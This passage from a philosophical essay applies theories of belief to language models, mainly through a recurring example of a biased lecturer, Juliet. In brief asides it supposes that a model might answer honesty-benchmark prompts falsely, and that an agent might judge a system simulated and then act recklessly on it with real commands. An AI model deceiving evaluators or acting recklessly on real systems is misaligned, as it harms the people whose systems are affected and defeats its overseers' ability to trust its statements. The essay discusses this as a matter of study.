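Intellectualism is the hardest view to apply to a language model. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen defined belief as a disposition to feel that a claim is true, but we can't apply this to a model without knowing whether it feels anything. Saul Kripke's version is more promising because it requires only that a normal speaker sincerely assents to a sentence on reflection. For a model, reflection could mean reasoning before it answers, but we would still need a test of sincerity. A model's answers to the neutral prompts in the MASK benchmark are a reasonable substitute, as long as it hasn't learned to answer those falsely too.

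The action-based view needs no such substitute. But it is hard to apply to models because much of what a model does is write, so its words and actions are often the same thing. The two are easier to tell apart in agents, which can write that a system is simulated and then send it real commands.

Schwitzgebel's account applies only partly to AI models, because it counts tendencies to feel things as part of a belief. Someone who believes there is beer in the fridge, for example, would tend to be surprised to find none. A model that said and did everything a believer would, but felt nothing, would lack some of these tendencies. We could treat all its beliefs as in-between cases, or leave feelings out of the definition of belief for machines.

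Schwitzgebel's practical argument is about people's self-deception, but a similar argument applies to AI developers. A company that took a model's admirable statements as its beliefs could become complacent about how the model behaves, just as Daniel is complacent about himself.

Contradictory stored beliefs should be easier to look for in a model than in Juliet, because researchers can search the model's activations for both beliefs. One of Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's methods uses response time, because they expect people to take longer to judge a claim they have to infer than one they have stored. Someone who has learned that there are eight planets should agree with that faster than with the claim that there are fewer than 127. This method would need adapting for a language model, which does about the same amount of computation for each piece of text it produces. Researchers could instead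 test whether the model needs to write out its reasoning to get the answer right.

The idea that beliefs shift also fits language models, whose stated probabilities can vary with the reasoning in each conversation. Rowbottom's first kind of shift, a change of information, happens whenever a user adds a fact to the prompt. It is less clear whether a model has anything like the moods that cause the second kind.

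Helton adds, in *The Revisability View of Belief*, that a state is a belief only if its owner, human or machine, is able to revise it rationally in response to any strong evidence against it that is available to her. She can have this ability without using it, for example when strong emotion blocks it. If no evidence could change Juliet's bias, it wouldn't be a belief. A language model can change its answer when a user gives it new evidence, but it will return to the old answer in a new conversation without that evidence. This is a reason to attribute the revised belief to the conversation and not to the model as a whole.

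### Choosing an answer for a purpose

Schwitzgebel gives different answers for the debate and for the student, which suggests that we should first ask why someone wants to know what Juliet believes. He says we attribute beliefs both to report what people would say and to predict and explain what they do. Most people's words and actions agree, so we rarely have to choose between these uses.

A student who wants to predict the marks Juliet will give him needs to know how she reacts to students like him. A journalist who wants to know whether she was honest in an interview should compare her answers with what she sincerely judges, and by that standard she was honest. Similarly, someone deciding whether to give an AI agent access to a company's network needs to know what it will do there, and knowing what it says when nobody presses it isn't enough.

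We can credit Juliet for assessing the research fairly and still criticise her for assuming that a Black student is less able. Marley-Payne adds that we should consider the people she harms as well as her self-understanding. Those people may find it easier to organise against unfair treatment if they can say that it comes from discriminatory beliefs rather than from unfortunate reactions in people whose beliefs are fine.

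To correct an error, we need to know what produces it. Frankish expects arguments to work better on reflective beliefs than on automatic ones, so giving Juliet more research papers to read is unlikely to improve her marking. Marking scripts anonymously would improve it at once without changing her attitudes. Similarly, if an AI agent acts recklessly because it thinks a system is simulated, clearer information should help. If it would act the same way whatever it thought, its developers need to restrict what it can do or train it differently.

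People may choose the purpose that suits them. A university facing a discrimination complaint could say that Juliet believes in equality and cite her articles as proof. The claim would be true in the sense that matters for a debate, but it wouldn't answer the complaint. People who attribute beliefs according to purpose should therefore say which purpose they have in mind.

Helton would object to letting our purposes settle what Juliet believes. She assumes that beliefs, if there are any, exist whether or not anyone recognises them, as calcium atoms do. Money, by contrast, exists only through something like people's agreement. If beliefs are like calcium, we can discover what they are but can't decide it. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum agree that there are deep facts about what people believe, even where everyday language gives no clear answer.

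Schwitzgebel replies that there isn't always one correct classification, only better and worse ways of describing the world, given our values and the facts. On this view, our purposes affect which facts about Juliet we call her belief, but they don't change the facts themselves. We can be wrong about how she marks, what she would bid for the ticket or what her mind has stored.

Further research could narrow even that choice. If psychologists found that a single stored claim about intelligence produced Juliet's low marks, her surprise and her low bids, they would have good reason to call it a belief, whatever their purpose. If they found a dozen unrelated habits instead, it would be hard to say what the second belief was.
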